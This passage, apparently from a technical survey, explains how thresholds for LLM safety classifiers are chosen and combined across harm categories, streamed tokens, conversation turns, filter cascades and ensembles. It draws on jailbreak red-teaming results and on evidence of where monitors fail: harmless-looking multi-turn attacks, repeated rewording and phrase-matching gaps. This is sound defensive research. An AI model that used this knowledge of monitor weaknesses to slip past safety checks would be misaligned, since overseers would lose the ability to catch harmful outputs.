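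Whoever sets the thresholds should be able to change them without rescoring every answer. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its decision rules in a separate specification for this reason. Evaluators rate how far an answer legitimises a harm and how far the answer enables it. In nine of the eleven categories, a rating of 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement rating counts.

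Rare categories offer little data for choosing a threshold. Llama Guard's dataset had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and Meta kept about a quarter of the data for testing, leaving roughly 22 self-harm prompts. If a guard catches 20 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of moderation tools, has 100 harmful examples in each category, but the uncertainty is still wide. Llama Guard 4 caught 77% of the examples about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a plausible range of 68% to 84%.

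The differences between categories can be larger than this uncertainty. In the same benchmark, OpenAI's moderation model caught 38% of the harmful examples in its weakest category and 95% in its strongest. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests guards against the policies of real platforms and regulators, reports an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech under Instagram's rules and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A single threshold therefore gives a deployer more protection in some categories than in others.

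Harmless requests are plentiful even when harmful ones are scarce, so a deployer can measure each category's false-positive rate much more precisely than its catch rate. This suggests setting a limit on the total false-positive rate and dividing it unequally among the categories. If the limit is 0.5%, the mass-casualty category could get 0.3%, which leaves about 0.018% for each of eleven others.

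### Are stricter thresholds for severe harms justified?

Request B illustrates the case for weighting the categories. A 3% chance of helping to kill many people is worse than a 45% chance of an insult, but a shared threshold of 0.5 doesn't account for the difference. With a weight of 1 for the minor categories, B outranks A whenever the mass-casualty weight is above 40, so this ranking doesn't depend on the weight being exactly 100.

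The score matters more. If B's true chance of harm is 0.3% instead of 3%, its weighted score drops from 3.0 to 0.3, well below A's. Scores this close to zero are hard to calibrate when harm is rare. A low threshold in a severe category also produces mostly false alarms. If one request in a million seeks help with a mass-casualty attack and the threshold flags 0.3% of harmless requests, the system refuses about 3,000 harmless requests for each one from an attacker. Many of those would come from biologists, doctors or emergency planners.

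Stricter thresholds for severe harms are therefore justified when the category's low scores have been checked on traffic that includes such professionals. Guards may be stricter about severe harms even before anyone adjusts a threshold. *Poly-Guard* found that attacks succeeded much less often in the EU AI Act's high-severity categories than in its other categories.

### Learning the weights, and counting benefits

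A learned combination avoids choosing the weights by hand, but it inherits whatever the labels leave out. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, trained two small language models to list the harms and benefits of answering a request. The models name the people affected, the actions that could affect them and the resulting effects. Each effect has a likelihood, a severity and a label for whether it is immediate. The harm score adds up all the effects:

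harm score = Σ (action weight × likelihood weight × severity weight × immediacy weight)

The researchers fitted all 28 weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset of synthetic prompts. Defamation got the highest weight of the 16 kinds of harmful action, above harm to children and self-harm. Benefits are subtracted from the score, but a benefit counted for only 7.59% of a comparable harm. Severity made little difference, except that minor harms counted for almost nothing. Effects with a likelihood below 30% also got a weight near zero, so the 3% chance of mass casualties in a request like B would add almost nothing to the score.

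These weights reflect how the prompts were labelled more than how serious the harms are. WildJailbreak marks prompts only as harmful or harmless, so a rule doesn't fit the labels any better by scoring one harmful prompt as far worse than another. Li and colleagues suggest that the weight on benefits may also be low because the labels undervalued helpfulness. A deployer can at least see and correct these weights, which isn't possible with a guard that combines its categories internally.

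The sum also depends on how many effects the models list. On average, they listed 15 affected parties for a harmful prompt and 10 for a harmless one. They also listed more harmful actions per party and more effects per action for harmful prompts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a harmless one, so much of the score may come from the length of the list.

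SafetyAnalyst's average F1 over six sets of prompts was 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. Its lead over WildGuard comes from benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, where a system that refused everything would score perfectly. On WildGuardTest, which also includes harmless prompts, WildGuard did better on both plain prompts (91.7 against 90.9) and adversarial ones (85.5 against 79.6). WildGuard was also faster, taking 0.22 seconds per prompt against 6.12.

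Studies that run several combination rules on the same category scores are scarce. The closest evidence here is a test in which Li and colleagues shuffled one kind of information at a time before adding up the effects. These are the F1 scores:

| Information shuffled | WildGuardTest, plain | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Severity | 90.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
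| Kind of harmful action | 88.6 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Benefits | 89.9 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| Likelihood | 82.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |

Of these four, shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 the most, while shuffling the severities barely changed it. But F1 counts a missed insult and a missed bioweapon request as equal errors, so this result doesn't show that a deployer can ignore severity. A fair comparison of the rules would need test requests with severity labels, including some like B. Once those labels exist, the comparison would take little compute, since every rule in this section can reuse the same stored scores.

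## Combining scores over tokens, turns and classifiers

Chat models usually show an answer while they are still writing it, so a streaming classifier has to score the text again every few tokens. If the system stops the answer at the first score that reaches the threshold, it is in effect comparing the threshold with the highest score so far. This is the same maximum rule, applied to successive scores instead of harm categories, and it gives longer answers more chances of a false alarm.

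### More checks, more false alarms

If each check wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless text and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 checks is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. Over 2,000 checks, it is 18%. Keeping the chance at 0.05% over 200 checks would require a false alarm rate of one in 400,000 per check.

Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. As with harm categories, the total can be anywhere from the rate of one check (0.01%) to the sum over all checks (2%). A deployer can also check less often, and *PGuard* (2026), a guard that reads the chat model's internal state, has a setting for this. Checking every tenth token would cut 200 checks to 20 and the worst case to 0.2%, but up to nine more harmful tokens could appear before the next check.

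A safer method is to count false alarms per answer instead of per check. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used complete labelled sequences to choose a threshold at which only a fixed share of the safe ones would trigger an alarm at any point. This automatically accounts for the dependence between checks. On two datasets of harmful conversations and answers, the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit, and alarms came earlier than with a more complicated statistical test. The guarantee depends on new traffic resembling the calibration data, so it may fail if answers become longer.

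*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that thresholds can transfer badly to new cases. Each test case contained ten attempts by an AI agent at the same task, and Gao set thresholds so that at least one safe attempt would trigger a false alarm in about 10% of cases. On new cases, the two main monitors gave false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. With a stricter 5% limit, another monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, although it ranked individual attempts well.

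Stopping early isn't always a good sign. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that cut off 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. Its threshold was chosen to stop answers early rather than to keep false alarms low. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked where unsafe content began in 300 answers. Two other streaming guards tended to stop before that point, possibly because they were reacting to suspicious words.

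### Maximum, window or moving average

Smoothing the scores over several tokens makes a single odd score less likely to stop an answer. Suppose a classifier gives four tokens the logits −3, −3, +4 and −3. A logit here is the logarithm of the odds that the text is harmful, so −3 means 5%, 0 means 50% and +4 means 98%. A sliding-window mean averages the last few logits. An exponential moving average updates a single stored number:

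new average = α × latest logit + (1 − α) × old average

With α = 0.5 and the first logit as the starting value, the rules give:

| Rule | Value after each token | Highest value | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | −3, −3, 4, 4 | 4 | 98% |
| Mean of the last two | –, −3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Mean of the last four | –, –, –, −1.25 | −1.25 | 22% |
| Exponential moving average | −3, −3, 0.5, −1.25 | 0.5 | 62% |

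At a threshold of 50%, every rule except the four-token mean flags the text. At 90%, only the maximum does. In a 16-token window, seven tokens would need a logit of +4 for the mean to rise above 0 if the rest were at −3.

Another option is to wait for a second flag. Qwen3Guard's streaming version counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, according to *Predict, Don't React* (2026). This rule would let the four tokens above through. It would remove almost all false flags if they were independent, but if half of them are followed by another, it only halves the number of false alarms.

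The choice matters most for long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. These are the error rates for two kinds of probe, each with two ways of combining token scores:

| Probe | How it combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long harmful prompts missed |
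|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention | Highest single tokens | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Attention | Highest 10-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The mean fails because a short harmful request hardly changes an average over so much code. If 100 tokens had a logit of +4 and the other 900,000 had −3, the mean would be −2.999. The highest moving average detects the request, but any one of hundreds of thousands of windows can also cause a false positive. The attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, were the only probes here that kept both error rates at about 3% or less. Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold on short prompts, so some of these errors may come from the threshold rather than the combining rule.

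### Training a probe to wait for evidence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also smooths its probe's logits. Cunningham and colleagues averaged them over a 16-token window in training and found that much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In deployment, they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, also had to change. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same text. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm on that shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

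The softmax-weighted loss gives each token t a weight that grows with its smoothed logit z:

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z)

The loss is the weighted sum of −log(probability given to the correct label). If the four smoothed logits are −3, −3, +4 and −3, the third token gets 99.7% of the weight:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.3 | 0.03 |
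| Harmless | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Training barely penalizes the probe for rating the other three tokens harmless when the exchange is harmful, but heavily penalizes the one confident mistake when the exchange is harmless, because in deployment that mistake would have cut off the answer. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number that succeeded, and using both worked best.

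### Adding up evidence over a conversation

A conversation can be harmful even if every turn looks harmless. No average of the turn scores can detect this, because an average is never higher than the highest score. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one turn and after twenty, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7.

A cumulative sum can reach it. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, add up how far each turn's logit exceeds κ, the average for harmless conversations, and never let the total G fall below 0:

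G_new = max(0, G_old + logit − κ)

In this invented conversation, κ is −3 and the system raises an alarm when G reaches 5:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Probability of harm | 5% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Total G | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The alarm comes at turn 5, though no single turn is more than 27% likely to be harmful. Suspicion can also decrease, since a turn with a logit of −6 would lower G by 3.

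Setting κ somewhat above the average logit of harmless turns keeps G from drifting upwards in long conversations. If κ equals that average, G drifts upwards by chance alone, because the logits vary from turn to turn and G can't go below 0. If the logits have a standard deviation of 1, G would average more than 7 after 100 harmless turns, well above the alarm level in the example. The drift would be barely noticeable in Yan and colleagues' main benchmark, where conversations last about five turns.

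On that benchmark, removing the cumulative sum raised SafeDream's false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, raised its catch rate from 88.7% to 93.8%, and made alarms come earlier. The sum may therefore have acted partly like a higher threshold. A fairer test would compare catch rates at the same false-positive rate.

Corll's formula is for software that sits between an application and a model and can't run a classifier of its own. It searches each turn for suspicious phrases, which have weights from 0.3 to 0.5, and blocks the conversation at 0.7:

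score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × extra categories matched

The formula also adds bonuses for rising scores and repeated messages. A conversation with four turns that each score 0.5 in one category gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while one with a single match of 0.3 in four turns gets 0.41. The formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2%). Corll built nearly all of the attacks from sentences in the categories the formula looks for, which probably made them easier to catch.

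The share of turns also distorts scores in short conversations. A single-turn conversation with one match of 0.3 scores 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the published formula would block it. The test would not have revealed this, because all 10,000 of its real conversations had at least three user turns.

Adding up scores works only if individual turns contain some signal that the scorer can detect. On SafeMTData, a set of attacks in innocuous language, Corll's phrases matched too rarely, so the formula detected none of the attacks. SafeDream, which reads a model's internal state, reached an AUROC of 0.915 on the same benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

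Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, compared several rules for combining scores across turns on synthetic eight-turn conversations. One signal measured how far each turn had drifted from the opening topic. Its maximum over the conversation had an AUROC of 0.55 and its sliding-window mean 0.54, both near chance, while GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript, scored 1.00. The maximum separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly for two of the three kinds of attack (0.99 and 1.00), but ranked them in reverse for the third (0.00), where the harmless conversations drifted more. No rule for combining turns would have fixed this, because the problem was in the signal itself.

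Running the classifier on the whole transcript is therefore the better choice where a deployer has the resources, though how well it works depends on the classifier. On a second set, with attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

### When several classifiers help

Combining classifiers helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent:

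| Rule | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 1% | 10% |
| Refuse if any flags | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Refuse if at least two flag | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Refuse if all three flag | 0.0001% | 27% |
| Refuse if the average score is high | 0.03% | 0.2% |

The last row assumes the bell curves used earlier and a threshold set to give the same false-positive rate as the majority vote. Averaging misses fewer harmful requests than a majority vote because it takes into account how confident each classifier is, while a vote counts a score just above the threshold the same as a near-certain one.

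If three classifiers made identical errors, any voting rule would perform like a single classifier. Partial overlap in their errors also removes much of the gain from combining them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, averaging the scores of three independent classifiers cuts the miss rate from 10% to 0.004%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the miss rate falls only to about 2%, and at 0.9 only to about 8%.

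Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, train one classifier for each layer of a model, keep those that do well on validation data, and take a majority vote. Each layer builds on the one before, so the classifiers probably make many of the same errors.

Anthropic combines a probe that reads the protected model's internal state with an external classifier that reads only the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that these two classifiers' scores on recorded jailbreaks were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. A weighted average of the probe's and external classifier's logits stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers tuned the weights on the test set, which overstates the benefit, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

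The production system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 also apply to logits, so an extreme score can outweigh a milder opposing one. If the probe's logit is +10 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is 4.15, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give only 57%.

### Input and output filters in series

Many systems run an input filter on the request and an output filter on the answer, and refuse if either flags. False positives from both count toward one limit, as they do across harm categories. If each filter independently flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the total is 1 − 0.9995², or just under 0.1%. If the limit is 0.1% and the input filter wrongly flags 0.08%, only about 0.02% is left for the output filter, unless both tend to flag the same exchanges.

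An input filter acts before the model answers, so it also refuses requests that the model would have declined or answered safely. Li and Zhan argue that this is the main reason input filters refuse too much. An output filter avoids this problem, but it scores the answer without the request needed to interpret it.

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used both filters. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. It used 50% more compute than their version of the two-filter system, but it refused about half as much traffic, and testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query.

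### Why the first stage of a cascade can have a low threshold

In a cascade, the first stage can't refuse anything by itself. A false alarm there costs some extra computing, and the user sees no refusal unless the second stage agrees:

refusal rate = share escalated × share of escalations refused

Anthropic's production system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, or about one escalation in 110. A probe used without escalation, with its threshold set high enough to refuse only 0.05% of traffic, would have missed more harmful exchanges.

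The first threshold also has to be low, because the second stage only checks exchanges that the first stage flags. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 94%. If the first stage catches only 80%, the cascade catches at most 80%, even if the second stage is perfect.

The price of a low threshold is computing:

cost = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage

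Before Anthropic used a probe, the first stage of its cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% of traffic escalated the figure is about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches what Cunningham and colleagues report.

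Google's cascade, described by Kramár and colleagues, uses the probe alone to clear prompts with low scores and flag those with high scores. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sending more than the optimal share increased the error, because Flash then overrode the probe on prompts where the probe was more reliable.

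Such a band works only if the first classifier's uncertain cases are the ones it gets wrong. The streaming guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* met this condition. Excluding the half of cases it was least confident about lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

### Anthropic's four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

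| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

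The compute savings are clear, but the robustness ranking is much less certain. One weakness in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the rates of the other three systems. The systems also did not all protect the same model, and the researchers changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through. Still, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the last system.

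Anthropic's announcement describes the last system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. Compared with the two-filter version in the table, the drop is about a third, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the last system. The announcement also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused.

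The refusal rates also differed from the researchers' target. They set the thresholds of the first two systems, and of the third system's second stage, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, these three systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The same threshold can therefore produce a refusal rate well below its target when the traffic changes, and it could also produce one above it.

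## Setting the threshold from data

Anthropic set most of its thresholds so that they would flag a fixed share of a public collection of conversations. This is one of five common rules for choosing a threshold without first working out what each kind of error costs:

| Rule | How to apply it | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Flag every score of 0.5 or more | Needs no data, and makes the fewest errors if the scores are calibrated |
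| Best F1 | Try many thresholds on labelled texts and keep the one with the highest F1 | Rewards both precision and the catch rate |
| Fixed flag rate | Score ordinary traffic and put the threshold where, say, 0.1% of it scores higher | Needs few labels and limits how often ordinary users meet a refusal |
| Fixed miss rate | Score labelled harmful texts and take the highest threshold that misses at most, say, 5% | Limits how much harm gets through |
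| Rubric value | Use the boundary that the written scoring rules give for a severity level | Needs no data and is easy to explain |

### The default of 0.5

A guard model that replies "safe" or "unsafe" has this threshold built in, because it normally gives whichever word has the higher logit. A deployer with access to the logits can choose a different threshold.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the threshold. Its benchmark has 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so both scored below their best at the default threshold. Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, flagged too much, and changing the threshold made little difference, probably because its scores bunch near 0 and 1. All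 three models gave confident scores even to texts that annotators had labelled "sensitive" because they were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

### How F1 can recommend flagging everything

A peak in F1 at 0.1 doesn't make 0.1 the right threshold for a service. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × harmful items flagged / (all items flagged + all harmful items)

Flagging one more item with probability s of being harmful adds, on average, 2s to F1's numerator and 1 to its denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2s is greater than the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result that if the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is half of the best F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold is never above 0.5.

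If the two guards' scores were calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both guards do far better. Llama Guard 3's precision on general English prompts, averaged over all catch rates, was 94%. The guards' scores must therefore be too low on this benchmark, and the low threshold compensates.

A classifier that has learned nothing may give every item the same score, the base rate b. Flagging everything then gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). The best threshold is half of that, b/(1 + b), which is always less than b, so every item is above it. Lipton and colleagues proved that maximising F1 with such a classifier always means flagging everything, however rare harm is.

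| Share of items that are harmful | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 66.67 |
| 37.5% | 54.55 |
| 25% | 40.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |

This seems to have happened on FlexBench, where Ding and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each level of strictness. In the strict regime, half of the items are harmful, so a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.67. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly that on both prompts and answers with the fitted threshold, while its own verdicts had scored 48.28 and 59.35. Fitting the threshold therefore raised F1 by up to 18 points, apparently by making the guard flag everything. A single match could be a coincidence, since WildGuard's own verdicts on answers also scored 66.67 in that regime, and its results in the other regimes show that it wasn't flagging everything. Two matches for one guard are less likely to be a coincidence, and WildGuard's fitted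 score on answers in the moderate regime, discussed earlier, is a third match.

Flagging everything can score a higher F1 than a guard that most services would prefer. When half the items are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67, while a guard that catches 33% of harmful items and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of only 48.

A good classifier won't end up flagging everything, but its best threshold still depends on the test set. With the bell curves used earlier, the same classifier gets these results:

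| Test set | Best F1 | False-positive rate at that threshold | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful | 0.96 | 3.7% | 97% |
| One in a thousand harmful | 0.61 | 0.024% | 55% |

On a service with 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the threshold from the set in which half the requests are harmful would cause about 37,000 false alarms a day and miss 34 harmful requests. The other threshold would cause about 240 false alarms a day and miss 453 harmful requests.

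Developers can penalise thresholds that flag everything by using macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless items. When half the data is harmful, flagging everything scores 67 on the harmful items and 0 on the harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is 33. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors whose thresholds maximised macro-F1 on validation data. The detectors that ranked prompts best were not always the best at low false-positive rates, so a deployer should decide on an acceptable false-positive rate before choosing a detector.

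The other is to set a limit on false positives and choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that meet it. *Gate AI* (2026) uses a limit of 1%, on the grounds that people start to ignore or bypass a detector that raises more false alarms than that.

### A fixed flag rate on ordinary traffic

A deployer can also set the false-positive rate directly. With 10,000 harmless requests and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. Real traffic includes some harmful requests, which would push the threshold up, so someone has to read the highest-scoring requests and remove the harmful ones. This takes little work, because requests that score far below the threshold don't affect it.

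Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used this rule with a target of 1%, measured on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection Anthropic also used. The rule works only if future traffic resembles the sample. Anthropic's thresholds flagged a smaller share of its own traffic than of WildChat. *Gate AI* includes a check for this problem, which finds the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on each source of data and measures how far apart those thresholds are.

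A fixed flag rate can also limit how much harmful traffic a system catches. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the system flags 0.05% of all traffic, it catches at most half of the harmful traffic, even with a perfect classifier.

### A fixed miss rate and the choice of harmful examples

Choosing a threshold that limits misses requires testing it on harmful requests, and if those are easy to classify, almost any threshold looks safe. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev as a filter on requests to a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jev returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by the developer. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set of blunt demands, and from the unsafe half of XSTest, which is harder to classify. The harmless requests came from the other half of XSTest.

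| Filter threshold | AdvBench prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 of 520 (67%) | 178 of 200 (89%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| 0.50 | 2 (0.4%) | 15 (7.5%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| 0.765 | 4 (0.8%) | 29 (14.5%) | 10 (4.0%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 let through two more AdvBench prompts and 14 more XSTest prompts. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so few of them were near either threshold. A deployer who would accept missing 1% of AdvBench prompts could choose 0.765, but the filter would then let through one in seven of the harder prompts.

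The best threshold for the filter may also differ from the best one for the whole system. The filter alone had its highest F1 at a threshold of 0.60. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari judged the final outcome, including the chat model's own refusals, the highest macro-F1 was at 0.74. A higher threshold makes sense for the whole system because the chat model refuses some of the requests that pass the filter. But part of the shift may come from replacing F1 with macro-F1.

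The choice of thresholds can also change which design looks better. The study included a more complicated system that blocked prompts scoring 0.90 or more, let through those scoring below 0.30, and had Jev check the chat model's answers to the rest. It answered 5.6% of all harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. The simple filter at 0.765 refused the same share of harmless prompts and answered 4.6% of harmful ones. After the researchers tuned the complicated system's thresholds too, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts.

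They chose and tested those thresholds on the same prompts. In a separate check, they used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones. On the remaining 40%, the filter refused 14% of the harmless prompts.

### Rubric values

FlexGuard's scoring rubric gives thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose regimes. Ding and colleagues compared them with thresholds that maximised F1 on a small validation set. The fitted thresholds raised average F1 by only about 1.5 points, from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on answers.

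In the moderate regime, the rubric's threshold did slightly better than the fitted one on both prompts (83.6 against 83.1) and answers (83.2 against 82.7). A threshold fitted to a few hundred examples can reflect chance patterns in them, while the rubric's threshold doesn't depend on any sample. But it is useful only if the classifier has learned to score by that rubric, as FlexGuard did.

### How much data a strict threshold needs

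The rise from 10% to 14% in the Jev study could be due to chance. The second group had only 100 harmless prompts, so 14 refusals are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 8% to 22%.

Lower false-positive rates require much more data to estimate. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless requests, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The relative uncertainty depends more on the number of flags than on the number of requests, so it would be the same for 10 flags in 1,000,000 requests, an observed rate of 0.001%.

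Seeing no flags also puts an upper limit on the flag rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no flags in 3,000 requests would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A deployer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. At the same confidence, a limit of 1% requires about 300 requests without a flag, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

A test that allows no flags often rejects a good threshold, though. These are the approximate numbers of requests needed to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and the chance that a threshold with a true rate of 0.05% passes:

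| Flags allowed | Harmless requests needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The deployer should run this test on new requests, because a threshold chosen to flag 10 of 10,000 requests will always flag 10 of those same requests, whatever its true flag rate.

The same arithmetic applies to misses, but harmful examples are scarcer. A guard that catches all 100 harmful requests in a test set could still have a true miss rate of up to 3%.

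Trying several candidates calls for a stricter test, because one of them may pass by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, faced this problem with guards that return only "block" or "allow". These guards give no score to set a threshold on, so the researchers varied the guard's written instructions. They used held-out attacks to calculate an upper limit on each version's miss rate, kept the versions whose limit was low enough, and chose the one that let through the most harmless requests.

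Suppose the limit is a 10% miss rate and the deployer accepts a 10% chance of wrongly approving a guard. A single version must catch 22 attacks out of 22. With 20 versions, the simplest correction divides the accepted chance by 20, so each one must catch 51 out of 51.

Jawad and colleagues also developed a search that uses earlier test results to write better instructions, while restricting what it learns from the held-out attacks so that the guarantee still holds. With GPT-5.4 mini as the guard, it gave these results on attacks hidden in documents and other outside content:

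| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed on new data | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |

The guarantee covers attacks like those in the sample, each tried once, so it doesn't extend to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version gets through. In simulations of up to 100 attempts per attack against a guard based on GPT-4o mini, two sets of instructions optimised without a limit eventually missed about 80% of attacks. The version with a 10% limit missed no more than 7%, but it also blocked 42% of harmless requests.

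### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits false positives by ranking harmless scores. It needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. The deployer proceeds in three steps:

1. Score n harmless requests that played no part in training or adjusting the classifier.
2. Multiply the target rate α by n + 1 and round down to get k.
3. Flag a new request only if its score is higher than the k-th highest score in the sample.

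With 999 requests and a target of 1%, k is 10, so the system flags anything that scores above the tenth-highest score. Papers usually state the rule with a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of sample scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The system flags the request if p is at most α, which gives the same decisions.

The guarantee holds because a new harmless request from the same source as the sample is equally likely, before anyone looks at the scores, to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of being among the top k is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower this chance, because a request that ties with the k-th score passes.

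Small samples can't support strict targets. With fewer than 99 requests and a target of 1%, k is 0, so the system can never flag anything. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 requests.

The guarantee is an average over all the samples the deployer might have drawn. With 999 requests and a target of 1%, about 46% of samples give a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 1%, and a rate as high as 1.7% would not be unusual. A deployer who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1% should flag only scores above the fifth-highest in the sample.

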